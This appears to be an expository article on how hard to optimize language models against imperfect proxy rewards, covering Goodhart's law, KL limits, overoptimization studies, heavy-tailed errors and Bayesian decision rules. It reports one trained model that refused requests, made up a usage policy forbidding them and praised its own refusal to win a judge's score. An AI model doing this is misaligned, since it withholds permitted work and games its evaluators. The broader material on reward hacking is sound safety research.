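# Choosing how hard to optimize an imperfect objective when its errors are uncertain

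## The decision a developer faces

Developers of AI systems can rarely optimize exactly what they want. They may want a chatbot to give helpful and accurate answers, but a person has to read each answer carefully to judge it, and training needs far more judgments than people can supply. So developers optimize a score that is easier to obtain and tends to rise when the answers improve. At first, the score and the quality of the answers rise together. With more optimization, the score keeps rising while quality levels off or falls, which researchers call overoptimization. The general pattern, in which a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target, is called Goodhart's law.

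The developer must therefore choose how much to optimize without knowing exactly when further optimization will start making the model worse. That point depends on flaws in the score that the developer knows only roughly, and stopping short of it misses possible improvement. Decision theory, the study of how to choose when consequences are uncertain, has several rules for such problems, and they can recommend very different amounts of optimization.

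### Proxy, true objective and error

The cheap score is a proxy, and what the developer wants is the true objective. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, lists "How helpful is this response?" among the objectives that are too costly to check at every step. Its substitute is a reward model, a neural network that learns to predict which answers people prefer. A language model writes two answers to the same prompt, an annotator marks the better one, and developers repeat this many thousands of times. They then fit the reward model so that preferred answers get higher numbers. The usual fit assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which an annotator prefers answer i to answer j with probability

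1 / (1 + exp(−(r_i − r_j)/s)),

where r is the value of an answer and s is the amount of noise in the annotators' choices. Two answers of equal value split the annotators evenly, and a gap of 2s gives the better answer about an 88 percent chance. With the reward model in hand, developers can optimize the language model against it without asking a person about each new answer.

The error on an answer is its proxy score minus its true value. Errors that average zero over ordinary answers can still do harm, because optimization favours high scores, and an answer can score high either by being good or by having a large positive error. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the proxy equals the true value plus random noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. In extremal Goodhart, selection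 reaches unusual outputs, where the old relation between score and value no longer holds. For example, longer answers may be better within the normal range but worse far outside it. In causal Goodhart, the score tracks quality only indirectly. Informative answers tend to be long, for instance, but padding an answer does not make it informative. In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with its own goals games the score.

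### The controls for optimization pressure

The reference policy is the model before any optimization against the proxy. Optimization pressure is how far the developer moves the model's behaviour away from the reference policy toward high proxy scores. Researchers usually measure this distance as a KL divergence. They divide each output's probability under the new model by its probability under the reference policy, then average the logarithm of that ratio over the new model's outputs. The KL divergence is zero for an unchanged model and is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural.

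The simplest control is n in best-of-n sampling: the model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The standard formula for the resulting distance is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This comes to 0.64 nats for n = 4, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and about 10 for n = 60,000, so applying strong pressure with best-of-n takes a very large number of samples. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Selection can at most produce the better output every time, which is a KL of log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is accurate when each output is improbable and n is small enough that the samples rarely contain repeats.

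A developer can instead rank outputs by proxy score, keep a fixed top fraction, and pick among them at random. Keeping the top fraction q gives a KL of −log q, or 2.3 nats for the top tenth. No output becomes more than 1/q times as likely as before. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used this method in a proposal for safer AI agents called quantilizers, which MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015).

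Reinforcement learning, which changes the model itself over many small steps, offers two more controls. One is training length, since a developer who stops earlier has usually moved the model less. The other is the weight λ on a KL penalty, with which training maximizes

average proxy score − λ·KL.

The optimum multiplies each output's reference probability by exp(score/λ) and rescales the results to sum to one. If one output scores λ higher than another, its odds relative to the other grow by a factor of about 2.7, so a small λ means strong optimization pressure.

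Some developers no longer use the KL penalty. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) mentions two large training efforts from 2025 that dropped it and still improved their models' reasoning. The paper also raises a more basic objection, that a KL limit caps the damage from a bad proxy without repairing the proxy. That seems right, and it is why the size of the limit matters so much when no better proxy is available.

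### Measuring the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurement of overoptimization in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Measuring true value at many levels of optimization would have taken an enormous number of human labels, so they replaced the humans with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model whose scores they defined as the truth. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labeled the one with the higher gold score as preferred, and they trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Then they optimized language models against the proxies and recorded the gold score at each level of optimization.

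The gold score rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that best-of-n followed

R(d) = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain in gold score over the reference policy and α and β are constants fitted to each proxy. This is a parabola. It peaks at d = α/(2β), with a gain of α²/(4β), and is back to zero at twice that pressure. They chose the formula after seeing data up to n = 1,000 and only then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted, so this was a real prediction and not just a curve drawn through known points. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, d(α − β log d), with a slower decline.

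Gao and colleagues offered an interpretation of the two constants. If the proxy were the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise, then raising the proxy score by one point would raise the expected true value by Var(value)/(Var(value) + Var(noise)), which is half a point when the variances are equal. The return is disappointing but always positive, and the curve never turns down. They therefore linked ordinary noise to α and put most of the decline, the β term, down to extremal Goodhart. (Heavy-tailed errors, whose extreme values are much more common than under a normal distribution, change the picture again.)

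Several of their other results bear on where the turning point lies:

- β fell smoothly as the reward model grew, so larger proxies tolerated more pressure.
- Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Beyond that, more data helped.
- A language model of 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one of 1.2 billion.
- A KL penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although they warned that this could depend on the training settings.
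- Reinforcement learning used up far more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain.

The last result means that a KL that is safe for one method is a poor guide to what is safe for another. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning on tasks such as summarization typically reached a KL of around 10 nats before true value began to drop, but that figure is specific to those tasks and reward models.

How much preference data should buy how much pressure is a question that Gao and colleagues left without a clean answer. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a simplified model in which the values of answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. A developer who has M comparisons and a KL budget of K can gain at most

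σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all answers that suit a given prompt. The data term has an intuitive source. Comparisons are informative only about the answers that appear in them, at most 2M of them, and the largest of N normal draws grows roughly like √(2 log N). So K should grow in step with log(pM), since a larger budget adds pressure that the data cannot support. In experiments with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters, the peak gold score did grow about as fast as √log M while M went from 600 to 300,000. That is slow growth: √log M rises by only 40 percent or so over this five-hundredfold range. I.e. more data moves the safe limit, but not by much. For the smallest proxies plain log M fitted about equally well, so the exact formula is less secure than the slowness.

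Newer systems show the same rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports it in direct preference optimization, which trains on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and smaller language models as proxies. When the proxies scored answers without reasoning first, most of the trained models reached the highest possible proxy score while their gold scores fell. Larger proxies delayed the fall, and a KL penalty did not prevent it.

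Gold scores kept rising when the proxies reasoned first and had been trained on the gold judge's own reasoning. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one of the trained models had learned to refuse the request, make up a usage policy that forbade it, and add a note praising the refusal. The gold judge scored this highly. Gao and colleagues had identified this as the main limitation of their own design, since a gold reward model can differ from what people want and the experiment cannot detect the difference. Measured turning points are much better evidence about the shape of the curve than about safe settings for a real system.

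### A running example

A made-up example of the same shape is enough to compare decision rules. Let the true gain over the reference policy at pressure d be

V(d) = d − c·d²,

which is the best-of-n formula with α = 1 and β = c. The error is either mild, with c = 0.05, or severe, with c = 0.25. These numbers are illustrative and d is in arbitrary units. (If d were the square root of KL, a pressure of 10 would mean 100 nats, far out of reach for best-of-n.)

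With mild error, the best pressure is 10, which gives a gain of 5. With severe error, the best pressure is 2, which gives a gain of 1, and any pressure above 4 leaves the model worse than the reference policy. The proxy score rises throughout in both cases, so it doesn't help the developer tell them apart. A trial run at low pressure also gives limited help. At d = 0.5, the true gain is 0.49 with mild error and 0.44 with severe error, and detecting that difference would take many human judgments.

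### Risk, ambiguity and misspecification

Not knowing c can mean facing risk, ambiguity or misspecification. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Formenti, 2026) defines these terms, following *Ambiguity Aversion and Model Misspecification* (Hansen and Marinacci, 2016). Risk is uncertainty about outcomes under a single probability model that the decision maker accepts. Ambiguity is uncertainty about which of several listed models is correct. Misspecification is the possibility that none of the listed models is correct.

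Daniel Ellsberg described an urn in 1961 that illustrates this. It holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in unknown proportion. A bet on red involves only risk, because the chance of winning is one in three, but a bet on black is ambiguous, because the chance could be anything from zero to two in three. If someone may also have slipped in green balls, the list of possible urns is incomplete, and the gambler faces misspecification as well.

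The developer faces risk if long experience has shown that one reward model in four has severe error. A developer who trusts the list of two values but has no basis for assigning odds to them faces ambiguity. If c is really 0.6, the list is wrong. A pressure of 2, the best choice under severe error, would then give 2 − 2.4 = −0.4, leaving the model worse than before even though that choice looked safe for both values on the list.

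Decision theorists, following the statistician Abraham Wald, have often assumed that the correct model is among those they consider. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) questions this assumption because every model is a simplification. But Hansen and Marinacci point out that if the set of possible misspecifications is too large, the analysis may offer the decision maker little of value. The decision maker therefore probably has to judge which errors are plausible.

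### The decision as a table

*Econometrics for Decision Making* (Manski, 2020) sets out the standard form of such a problem: a set of options, a list of possible states of the world, and a payoff for each option in each state. Here the options are levels of pressure, the states are the two values of c, and the payoff is the true gain.

| Pressure d | Gain if error is mild (c = 0.05) | Gain if error is severe (c = 0.25) |
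| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 1.8 | 1 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 0 |
| 6 | 4.2 | −3 |
| 10 | 5 | −15 |
| 12 | 4.8 | −24 |

A developer can rule out some options without judging which state is likelier. A pressure of 2 beats every lower pressure in both columns, and 10 beats every higher one. Manski says the advice to avoid such dominated options is almost universally accepted. The remaining options are pressures from 2 to 10, where each increase improves the outcome if the error is mild and worsens it if the error is severe.

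A developer could estimate c and act as if the estimate were exact, which Manski calls as-if optimization. With an estimate of 0.05, the developer would choose 10, and would lose 15 if the error turned out to be severe. Manski advises judging any such procedure by how it performs across all the states that might be true.

Manski sees no clearly best way to choose among the options that remain, and the main rules use different criteria. The Bayesian rule picks the option with the highest average payoff, given a probability for each state. Maximin picks the option with the highest worst-case payoff. Minimax regret picks the option with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is the shortfall from the best option's payoff in the true state. In the example, maximin picks a pressure of 2, minimax regret picks about 4.5, and the Bayesian rule can pick anything from 2 to 10, depending on the probabilities.

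## How the shape of the error sets the safe amount of pressure

To apply any of these rules, a developer needs to know how much each level of pressure would gain under each kind of error. In the running example, the constant c determines these gains. For a real proxy, they depend on the distribution of the errors, especially on which outputs get the largest ones. With some errors, a developer can optimize as hard as the budget allows, while with others, strong pressure wastes effort or leaves the model worse than it was.

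### Optimization as selection

Write G for the true value of an output and M for its proxy score, so that

M = G + error.

The developer draws outputs from the reference policy and keeps those with M above a threshold m. Raising m reduces the share q of outputs kept, and the pressure is −log q nats. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) uses this model, which does not assume any particular training method.

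Bayes' rule gives the effect on true value. Among the kept outputs, the share with value g is proportional to

(share with value g before selection) × P(M > m given G = g).

The second factor is the pass rate. Selection raises the average true value if better outputs have higher pass rates, leaves it unchanged if the pass rate is the same at every value, and lowers it if bad outputs pass more often than good ones. The effect of raising m therefore depends on how the pass rates change.

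### Normally distributed errors

Suppose that G and the error are independent and normal, both with mean zero. An output with score m has some value g and an error of m − g, and the density of that combination is proportional to

exp(−g²/(2·Var(G))) · exp(−(m − g)²/(2·Var(error))).

The exponent is quadratic in g, so G is still normal once the score is known. Its mean lies where the density peaks, which gives the ratio that Gao and colleagues used:

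E[G | M = m] = m · Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(error)).

When the true value and the error are normal with equal variances, a score of 4 predicts a true value of 2, because normal probabilities fall off very fast. If both variances are 1, a value of 2 with an error of 2 is about 55 times as likely as a value of 0 with an error of 4. High scores therefore tend to come from outputs whose true value and error are both moderately high.

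More pressure always increases the expected true value here, but each additional nat of KL adds less. For the policy that maximizes proxy score minus λ·KL, with both variances equal to 1, the expected true value is √KL. With d = √KL, this is the running example with c = 0, and the only reason to stop is the resources that optimizing uses.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang proved that the correlation between score and true value among the kept outputs still goes to zero, because those outputs all have nearly the same score. A developer who stopped when that correlation became small would stop too early.

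### Heavy-tailed errors

An error has a heavy tail if P(error > x) falls more slowly than any exponential curve as x grows. For example, let the error exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1, and let G be normal with variance 1 as before. An output of value g then passes with probability 1/(m − g)³. An output of value 1 is 1.37 times as likely to pass as an output of value 0 at m = 10, but only 1.03 times as likely at m = 100. True values near 100 essentially never occur, so almost every output that passes at m = 100 has a huge error, and a slightly better output needs only a slightly smaller one. As m grows, the average value of the kept outputs therefore approaches that of unselected outputs.

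The table compares this error with a normal error of the same variance (0.75). Before selection, the correlation between score and true value is 0.76 in both cases, and the average true value is zero.

| Share of outputs kept | Pressure in nats | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, heavy-tailed error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 1.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 2.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
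| 3% | 3.5 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 2.5 | 0.3 |
| 1 in a million | 13.8 | 3.7 | 0.03 |

The two errors are almost impossible to tell apart until the developer selects more strictly than the top tenth. Beyond that point, the developer loses nearly all of the gain if the error is heavy-tailed.

When the error is independent of G, too much pressure wastes the optimization but does not push the expected true value below the baseline. The pass rate for an output with true value g is P(error > m − g), which cannot fall as g rises, because a better output needs less error to pass. So selection never favours worse outputs, whatever the distribution of the error. The same argument covers best-of-n and the KL-penalized optimum, since both give more weight to higher scores. The losses under severe error in the running example therefore cannot come from an independent error.

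Exponential errors fall in between. Each extra point of error is as hard to get as the last, so beyond some threshold a higher score carries no further information about G. El-Mhamdi and Hoang worked out the case where G is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the error averages 1, the expected true value rises from 0.5 to 0.58 and stays there. If the error averages 0.1, the expected true value levels off at 0.9.

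The type of tail determines where the true value ends up as pressure increases, but not how much pressure it takes to get there. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated best-of-n with errors from Student's t-distribution, which has a heavy tail that gets thinner as its degrees of freedom increase. With 6 or fewer degrees of freedom, the true value had started to fall by n = 512 in every setting. With 30, it was still rising, although theory guarantees an eventual decline. A heavy tail may therefore make no difference at any pressure the developer can apply in practice.

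El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough stopping point for when G is bounded and the error's tail follows a power of x. If ρ is the correlation between proxy and true value before selection, the developer should keep at least a share of about √(1/ρ² − 1) of the outputs. This gives 14 percent for a correlation of 0.99, and keeping only the top 1 percent would take a correlation of 0.99995. These strict limits depend heavily on G being bounded. In the table, where G is normal, selection helps down to about the top tenth with a correlation of only 0.76, because there are much better outputs left to find. If G has a heavier power-law tail than the error, extreme scores mostly reflect extreme value, and the proxy becomes more reliable under pressure.

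### Why a KL limit does not prevent the waste

A strict limit on KL does not necessarily keep the policy away from outputs with huge errors, as Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. If proxy scores under the reference policy are heavy-tailed, then for any KL limit above zero and any target score, some policy within the limit has an average proxy score above the target. When G is light-tailed, that policy can have essentially the same true value as the reference policy.

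Their construction is simple. Choose a very high score t, and raise the probability of scoring above t to A/t. This adds at least about A to the average score. The KL cost is roughly

(A/t) · log[(A/t)/P(M > t)].

For a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence from the reference shrinks toward zero as t increases. With the 1/x³ tail, A = 100 and t = 1,000,000, one output in 10,000 scores above a million. This raises the average score by more than 100 with a divergence of about 0.003 nats. If scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, the same increase would require 5,000 nats. If G is normal with variance 1, no policy within 0.003 nats of the reference can raise the average of G by more than 0.08.

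Kwa and colleagues extended the proof to language models that write one token at a time and receive a score for the finished text. The proof shows that such policies exist, but training may not find them. They say the outcome under a KL penalty depends on the training dynamics, but they think true value would probably end up near the baseline under a fixed KL cap. They proved the opposite for light-tailed, independent errors. In that case, if G has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the expected true value without limit.

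Kwa and colleagues also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. Scores for text from a chat model looked roughly normally distributed, although the far tail is hard to estimate from samples. A search for strings with unusually high scores found little to exploit. A policy that produced the best string in 1 percent of its outputs would add 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by less than 0.03. This is reassuring about the KL loophole, at least for those two models and that search method. However, Gao and colleagues found that true value does fall under optimization pressure, which light-tailed independent errors cannot explain. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on the true value.

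A different penalty can close the loophole. Where KL averages the logarithms of the probability ratios, the Rényi divergence of order 2 takes the logarithm of their average, so a huge ratio on a few outputs counts for much more. The policy that cost 0.003 nats of KL makes its extreme outputs about 10¹⁴ times as likely as before, and its Rényi divergence is about 23 nats. (Order 2 is closely related to the chi-squared penalties in some worst-case methods.)

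*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that limiting the Rényi divergence limits how much the average proxy reward can rise. The theorem applies when the probability of a score above x falls at least as fast as exp(−x^θ), up to scaling. A θ of 2 corresponds to normal tails, and a θ below 1 allows heavy ones. At a Rényi divergence of D, the average proxy reward can rise by at most a constant times (D + constant)^(1/θ), plus another constant. The theorem does not cover power-law tails such as 1/x³. More importantly, it bounds only the proxy reward, and a policy can still lose true value when its proxy reward rises only modestly.

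Zhang and colleagues also trained a small language model on proxy scores that they had raised to powers of up to 10, which fattens the tails but keeps the ranking. With a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. With Rényi penalties of order 2 to 10, it mostly rose and levelled off. This is encouraging, but every penalty had the same weight, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than KL, so part of the improvement may come from optimizing less.

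Best-of-n does not have this loophole, because it makes no output more than n times as likely as it was before selection. It can still waste effort, as any selection eventually does when the error is heavy-tailed and independent.

### Four cases of Goodhart's law

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, classify what can happen as the threshold rises, using the expected true value of the kept outputs and the correlation between proxy and true value among those outputs.

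| Case | What happens as the threshold rises | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | The correlation stays positive and true value approaches its maximum | True value with a heavier power-law tail than the error |
| Benign | The correlation goes to zero, but true value still approaches its maximum | Independent normal value and error |
| Weak | True value stays below some level short of its maximum | Normal value with an independent, heavy-tailed error |
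| Strong | True value approaches its minimum | Some errors that depend on the true value |

(El-Mhamdi and Hoang had used "strong" for a negative correlation among the kept outputs. By that definition, a bounded true value with an independent power-law error is already a strong case, although its expected true value only returns to average.)

Independent errors can produce the first three cases but never the strong one, because they cannot push the expected true value below its average.

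### Errors that depend on the true value

The normal case extends easily to an error that is correlated with G. The formula becomes

E[G | M = m] = m · (Var(G) + Cov)/(Var(G) + Var(error) + 2·Cov),

where Cov is the covariance of G and the error. The prediction turns negative when Cov is below −Var(G). With Var(G) = 1, Var(error) = 4 and Cov = −1.5, for example, a score of 4 predicts a true value of −1, even though every tail is light. Majka and El-Mhamdi rule this out by assuming that G varies more than the error. In practice it is probably not the main danger, because such a proxy misleads at every pressure, and a short trial would show that high-scoring outputs are worse.

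An error whose spread changes with the true value is harder to notice. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which G is normal with variance 1. The error is normal with variance 4 when G lies between −1 and 1, and is zero otherwise. The proxy is unbiased at every level of quality and exactly right about the best outputs. But an excellent output has to earn a score of 10 by being worth 10, whereas a mediocre one can get there with an error of about 9, which is vastly more likely. Under strong pressure, then, nearly all of the kept outputs are mediocre. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit of the expected true value at 0. It seems to be 1, because within the mediocre range the best outputs need the least error. Either way, reducing the error on good outputs has turned unlimited improvement into a low ceiling.)

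Gui and colleagues proved a general version for a bounded G. If the error is normal and its spread peaks at a single level of true value, best-of-n drives the expected true value to that level. When the errors are widest for bad outputs, the result is worse than picking at random. In one of their simulations where best-of-n lowered the true value in this way, the proxy had 83 percent ranking accuracy, so good average accuracy does not prevent this failure.

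For problems with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimated when the reversal comes. Suppose that the scores of right answers are normal with mean μ_r and standard deviation σ_r, and those of wrong answers are normal with a lower mean μ_w but a larger standard deviation σ_w. The best-scoring wrong answer catches up with the best-scoring right one at roughly

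n = exp((μ_r − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_r)²)).

The turning point is very sensitive to the spread of the errors. If the means differ by 1 and the standard deviations are 1 and 1.5, it comes at about 7 samples. If the standard deviations are 1 and 1.25, it comes at about 3,000.

Yano and colleagues then scored 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairs of a problem and a language model. Right answers had higher average scores, but wrong answers' scores often had the larger variance, which is the condition for an eventual reversal. Gui and colleagues rarely found actual failures. The top-scoring answers were worse than average in only six of the 65 combinations of reward model and task they tested, all six in code generation. One of those reward models did best at n = 2 and had lost about 6 percentage points of accuracy by n = 32, and three others did harm as soon as there was any selection. The two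 results are compatible because Gui and colleagues had only 32 answers per prompt, and many of the turning points the formula predicts could lie well beyond n = 32.

Majka and El-Mhamdi constructed a strong case. Let G be exponential with mean 1, so that the worst possible value is zero. An output of value g gets an error above x with probability

exp(−g(x^k − 1)) for x ≥ 1,

where k is a positive constant (they use a slightly more general formula with a scale parameter). Outputs with g close to zero are therefore far more likely to get a huge error. Averaged over all outputs, the chance of an error above x is 1/x^k, an ordinary heavy tail. Among outputs with an error above x, however, G is exponential with mean 1/x^k. Extreme scores consist almost entirely of error, so for large m

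E[G | M > m] ≈ 1/m^k.

At a threshold of 100, the expected true value has dropped from 1 to about 0.0001 with k = 2, and to about 0.000001 with k = 3. A larger k means a lighter tail, so the expected true value falls further when the tail is lighter. This happens because an error of 100 is rarer with a lighter tail, and only worse outputs can produce it.

That comparison uses the same threshold for both tails, but a threshold of 100 is more selective when the tail is lighter. The share of outputs that pass is also about 1/m^k, or one in 10,000 for k = 2 and one in a million for k = 3. Under strong enough pressure, the expected true value therefore roughly equals the share kept, whatever k is. The two tails are then about equally dangerous at the same pressure in nats.

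If the error had the same 1/x^k distribution but were independent of quality, the expected true value would return to its average of 1. The two errors have identical histograms, but optimizing achieves nothing on average with the independent error and selects the worst outputs available with the other. Tail weight alone therefore does not determine the right pressure, since even a normal error does more harm than a heavy-tailed one if the normal error is widest for bad outputs and the heavy-tailed error is independent of quality.

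Checking the error separately at each level of quality may not be enough either. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed an error with mean zero and the same variance at every value of G, but with a slightly thicker power-law tail at lower values of G. G has no lower limit in their example, and the expected true value goes to minus infinity as the threshold rises.

### Is the model too simple?

Any proxy can be written as G plus an error, because the error is whatever is left over. The strong assumption is that this error behaves like noise unrelated to quality. Critics object that proxies usually fail through extremal Goodhart instead, where they stop tracking value on unusual outputs. A reviewer may be good at spotting bugs in ordinary code but miss a flaw that someone has deliberately hidden. The error is then large because the code is bad in a particular way, so it can't be treated as independent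 noise.

The objection seems right about independence. Kwa and colleagues accept that real errors probably violate the assumption, and *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, a forum version of their work, calls it the weakest part of the earlier argument. Their theorem about KL limits does not need it. The forum version adds that if G itself is heavy-tailed, there is no guarantee, and the expected true value could go to minus infinity. The result that light-tailed errors make strong optimization safe does need independence.

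The results on dependence answer part of the objection. Pass rates can describe the deceptive code as a kind of bad output that passes more often than good ones. But the forms of dependence in these examples were chosen for illustration, and nobody has shown that real reward models follow any of them. Selection also can only reweight outputs that the reference policy already produces. If training discovers a trick that the reference policy would use once in a trillion samples, the trick has a pass rate in principle, but the developer has no data on it.

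Both curves in the running example eventually fall below zero, which independent errors cannot cause. A developer who is unsure which curve applies is therefore unsure which outputs get the large errors. Knowing the overall distribution of the errors would not resolve that uncertainty.

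## Maximizing expected true value with one prior

The Bayesian rule picks the pressure with the highest average true gain, so it needs a probability for each way the proxy might err. These probabilities, the developer's prior, may come from experience with earlier reward models or from little more than judgment, but the rule uses them in the same way.

### The running example

The true gain d − c·d² is linear in c, so the average gain is

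E[V(d)] = d − E[c]·d²,

where E[c] is the average of c under the prior. This peaks at

d = 1/(2·E[c]),

with an average gain of 1/(4·E[c]). The table shows the result for several priors.

| Chance of severe error | E[c] | Best pressure | Average gain | Gain if mild | Gain if severe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 0.052 | 9.62 | 4.81 | 4.99 | −13.5 |
| 10% | 0.07 | 7.14 | 3.57 | 4.59 | −5.61 |
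| 25% | 0.10 | 5 | 2.5 | 3.75 | −1.25 |
| 50% | 0.15 | 3.33 | 1.67 | 2.78 | 0.56 |
| 75% | 0.20 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 2.19 | 0.94 |

The best pressure depends only on the average of c. A developer who is certain that c is 0.15 chooses the same pressure as one who gives even odds to 0.05 and 0.25, so uncertainty alone is not a reason for caution here. The best pressures for 0.05 and 0.25 are 10 and 2, but averaging them would be a mistake, because the resulting pressure of 6 gains only 0.6 on average.

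Unlikely but very bad errors can still greatly lower the best pressure, because they raise the average of c. If a developer with even odds adds a 1 percent chance that c is 10, the best pressure drops from 3.33 to about 2.

When the chance of severe error is below 37.5 percent, the best pressure is above 4, so the model will be worse than the reference policy if the error is severe. The Bayesian developer accepts this risk because the gains in the more likely case outweigh it. A developer who considers large losses worse than their size suggests can give them more weight in the payoffs and apply the same rule.

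### The optimizer's curse

Developers often choose among many options, such as prompts or saved versions of a model, using a noisy estimate of how good each one is. Even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning that its error averages zero, the highest estimate is too high on average, because an option is more likely to rank first if its error is positive. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name.

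If three options are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate exceeds the true value by 0.85 on average. With 30 options, the excess is about 2, according to a textbook passage in Luke Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011). Real differences between the options reduce the excess. When the true values of three options are one standard deviation apart, the average excess is 0.54, even though the decision maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time. Smith and Winkler originally reported 0.22, but published a correction in 2007 because of a mistake in their simulation.

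The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse makes the forecast too optimistic but doesn't necessarily make the decision bad. If all the estimates are equally noisy and nothing else distinguishes the options, the one with the highest estimate is still the best choice, though the developer should expect less from it than its estimate.

The choice itself can be wrong when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article by the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The action with the highest estimate is one of the −$20 actions about nine times in ten.

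### Correcting the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence about an option's true value. The decision maker starts with a prior for the true values, describes how noisy the estimates are, and uses Bayes' rule to compute each option's posterior mean, which is its expected true value given all the estimates. The decision maker then picks the option with the highest posterior mean.

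For Arbital's ten actions, suppose the prior is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation $20. The best estimate in the noisy group is typically around $96, which the correction reduces to $3.70. The best estimate in the precise group is typically around $12 and barely changes, so the decision maker now picks one of the good actions.

The correction works because it conditions on the estimates, which the decision maker knows. An unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, but the decision maker doesn't know the true value. The posterior mean is right on average for a given set of estimates. Since the choice depends only on those estimates, the chosen option's expected true value equals its posterior mean, however many options there were. This removes the predictable disappointment, provided the prior and the noise model are correct.

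If the decision maker has no other prior, the estimates can help supply one. Suppose estimates of many similar options have a variance of 5, and measurement noise accounts for 4 of it. The true values then have a variance of about 1, so the decision maker should keep only a fifth of each estimate's distance from the average. Statisticians call this approach hierarchical Bayes. Gelman used it, as did Smith and Winkler.

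With a correct posterior, the developer needs no separate cap on optimization pressure. For any set of estimates, the option with the highest posterior mean has the highest expected true value, so ruling options out can't improve the average result. A cap helps when the developer maximizes the raw proxy, because the proxy score doesn't include the likely harm. In the running example, the proxy score rises without limit, but the corrected objective d − E[c]·d² has a peak. A developer with even odds who maximizes that objective as hard as possible will still stop at a pressure of 3.33.

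### A test with self-improving language models

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the curse in language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round, a model proposed four rewrites, and the best one replaced the current instruction if it scored higher on a small set of test questions. Hu and Tang measured true accuracy on 600 other questions. With 16 test questions, the final instruction's score exceeded its true accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points, depending on the setting. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points.

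They also derived when to accept a rewrite. Let μ be the average true effect of a rewrite, s the standard deviation of those effects, and e the standard deviation of the measurement noise. If the noise is independent across rewrites, the posterior mean of the best one is positive only when its measured gain exceeds

−μ·e²/s².

After the first round, most rewrites made the instruction worse, so μ was negative and the threshold was above zero. For example, suppose the average rewrite makes the instruction 2 points worse and s is 4 points. If the noise is 8 points with 16 questions, the developer should accept only measured gains above 8 points. With 256 questions, the noise falls to 2 points and the threshold falls to half a point.

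In complete runs, however, a version of this rule that used values of μ and s from a pilot did not beat accepting any measured improvement. One likely reason is that the derivation assumes new test questions in every round, but these loops reused the same ones. An instruction accepted because of a lucky score keeps that score, and later rewrites have to beat it. Accepting any measured improvement therefore already includes something like a threshold, although Hu and Tang did not measure this effect separately. The rule also uses the posterior mean to maximize expected improvement in the current round, which is right for a single decision but ignores the effect on later rounds.

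### Cases where a moderate score is best

How much the correction changes the choice depends on the errors. A team at AI Safety Camp, which organizes short research projects, simulated several cases for its *AISC team report* (2023). They assumed the agent knows the exact distributions of the true value and the error, and computed the expected true value at each proxy score.

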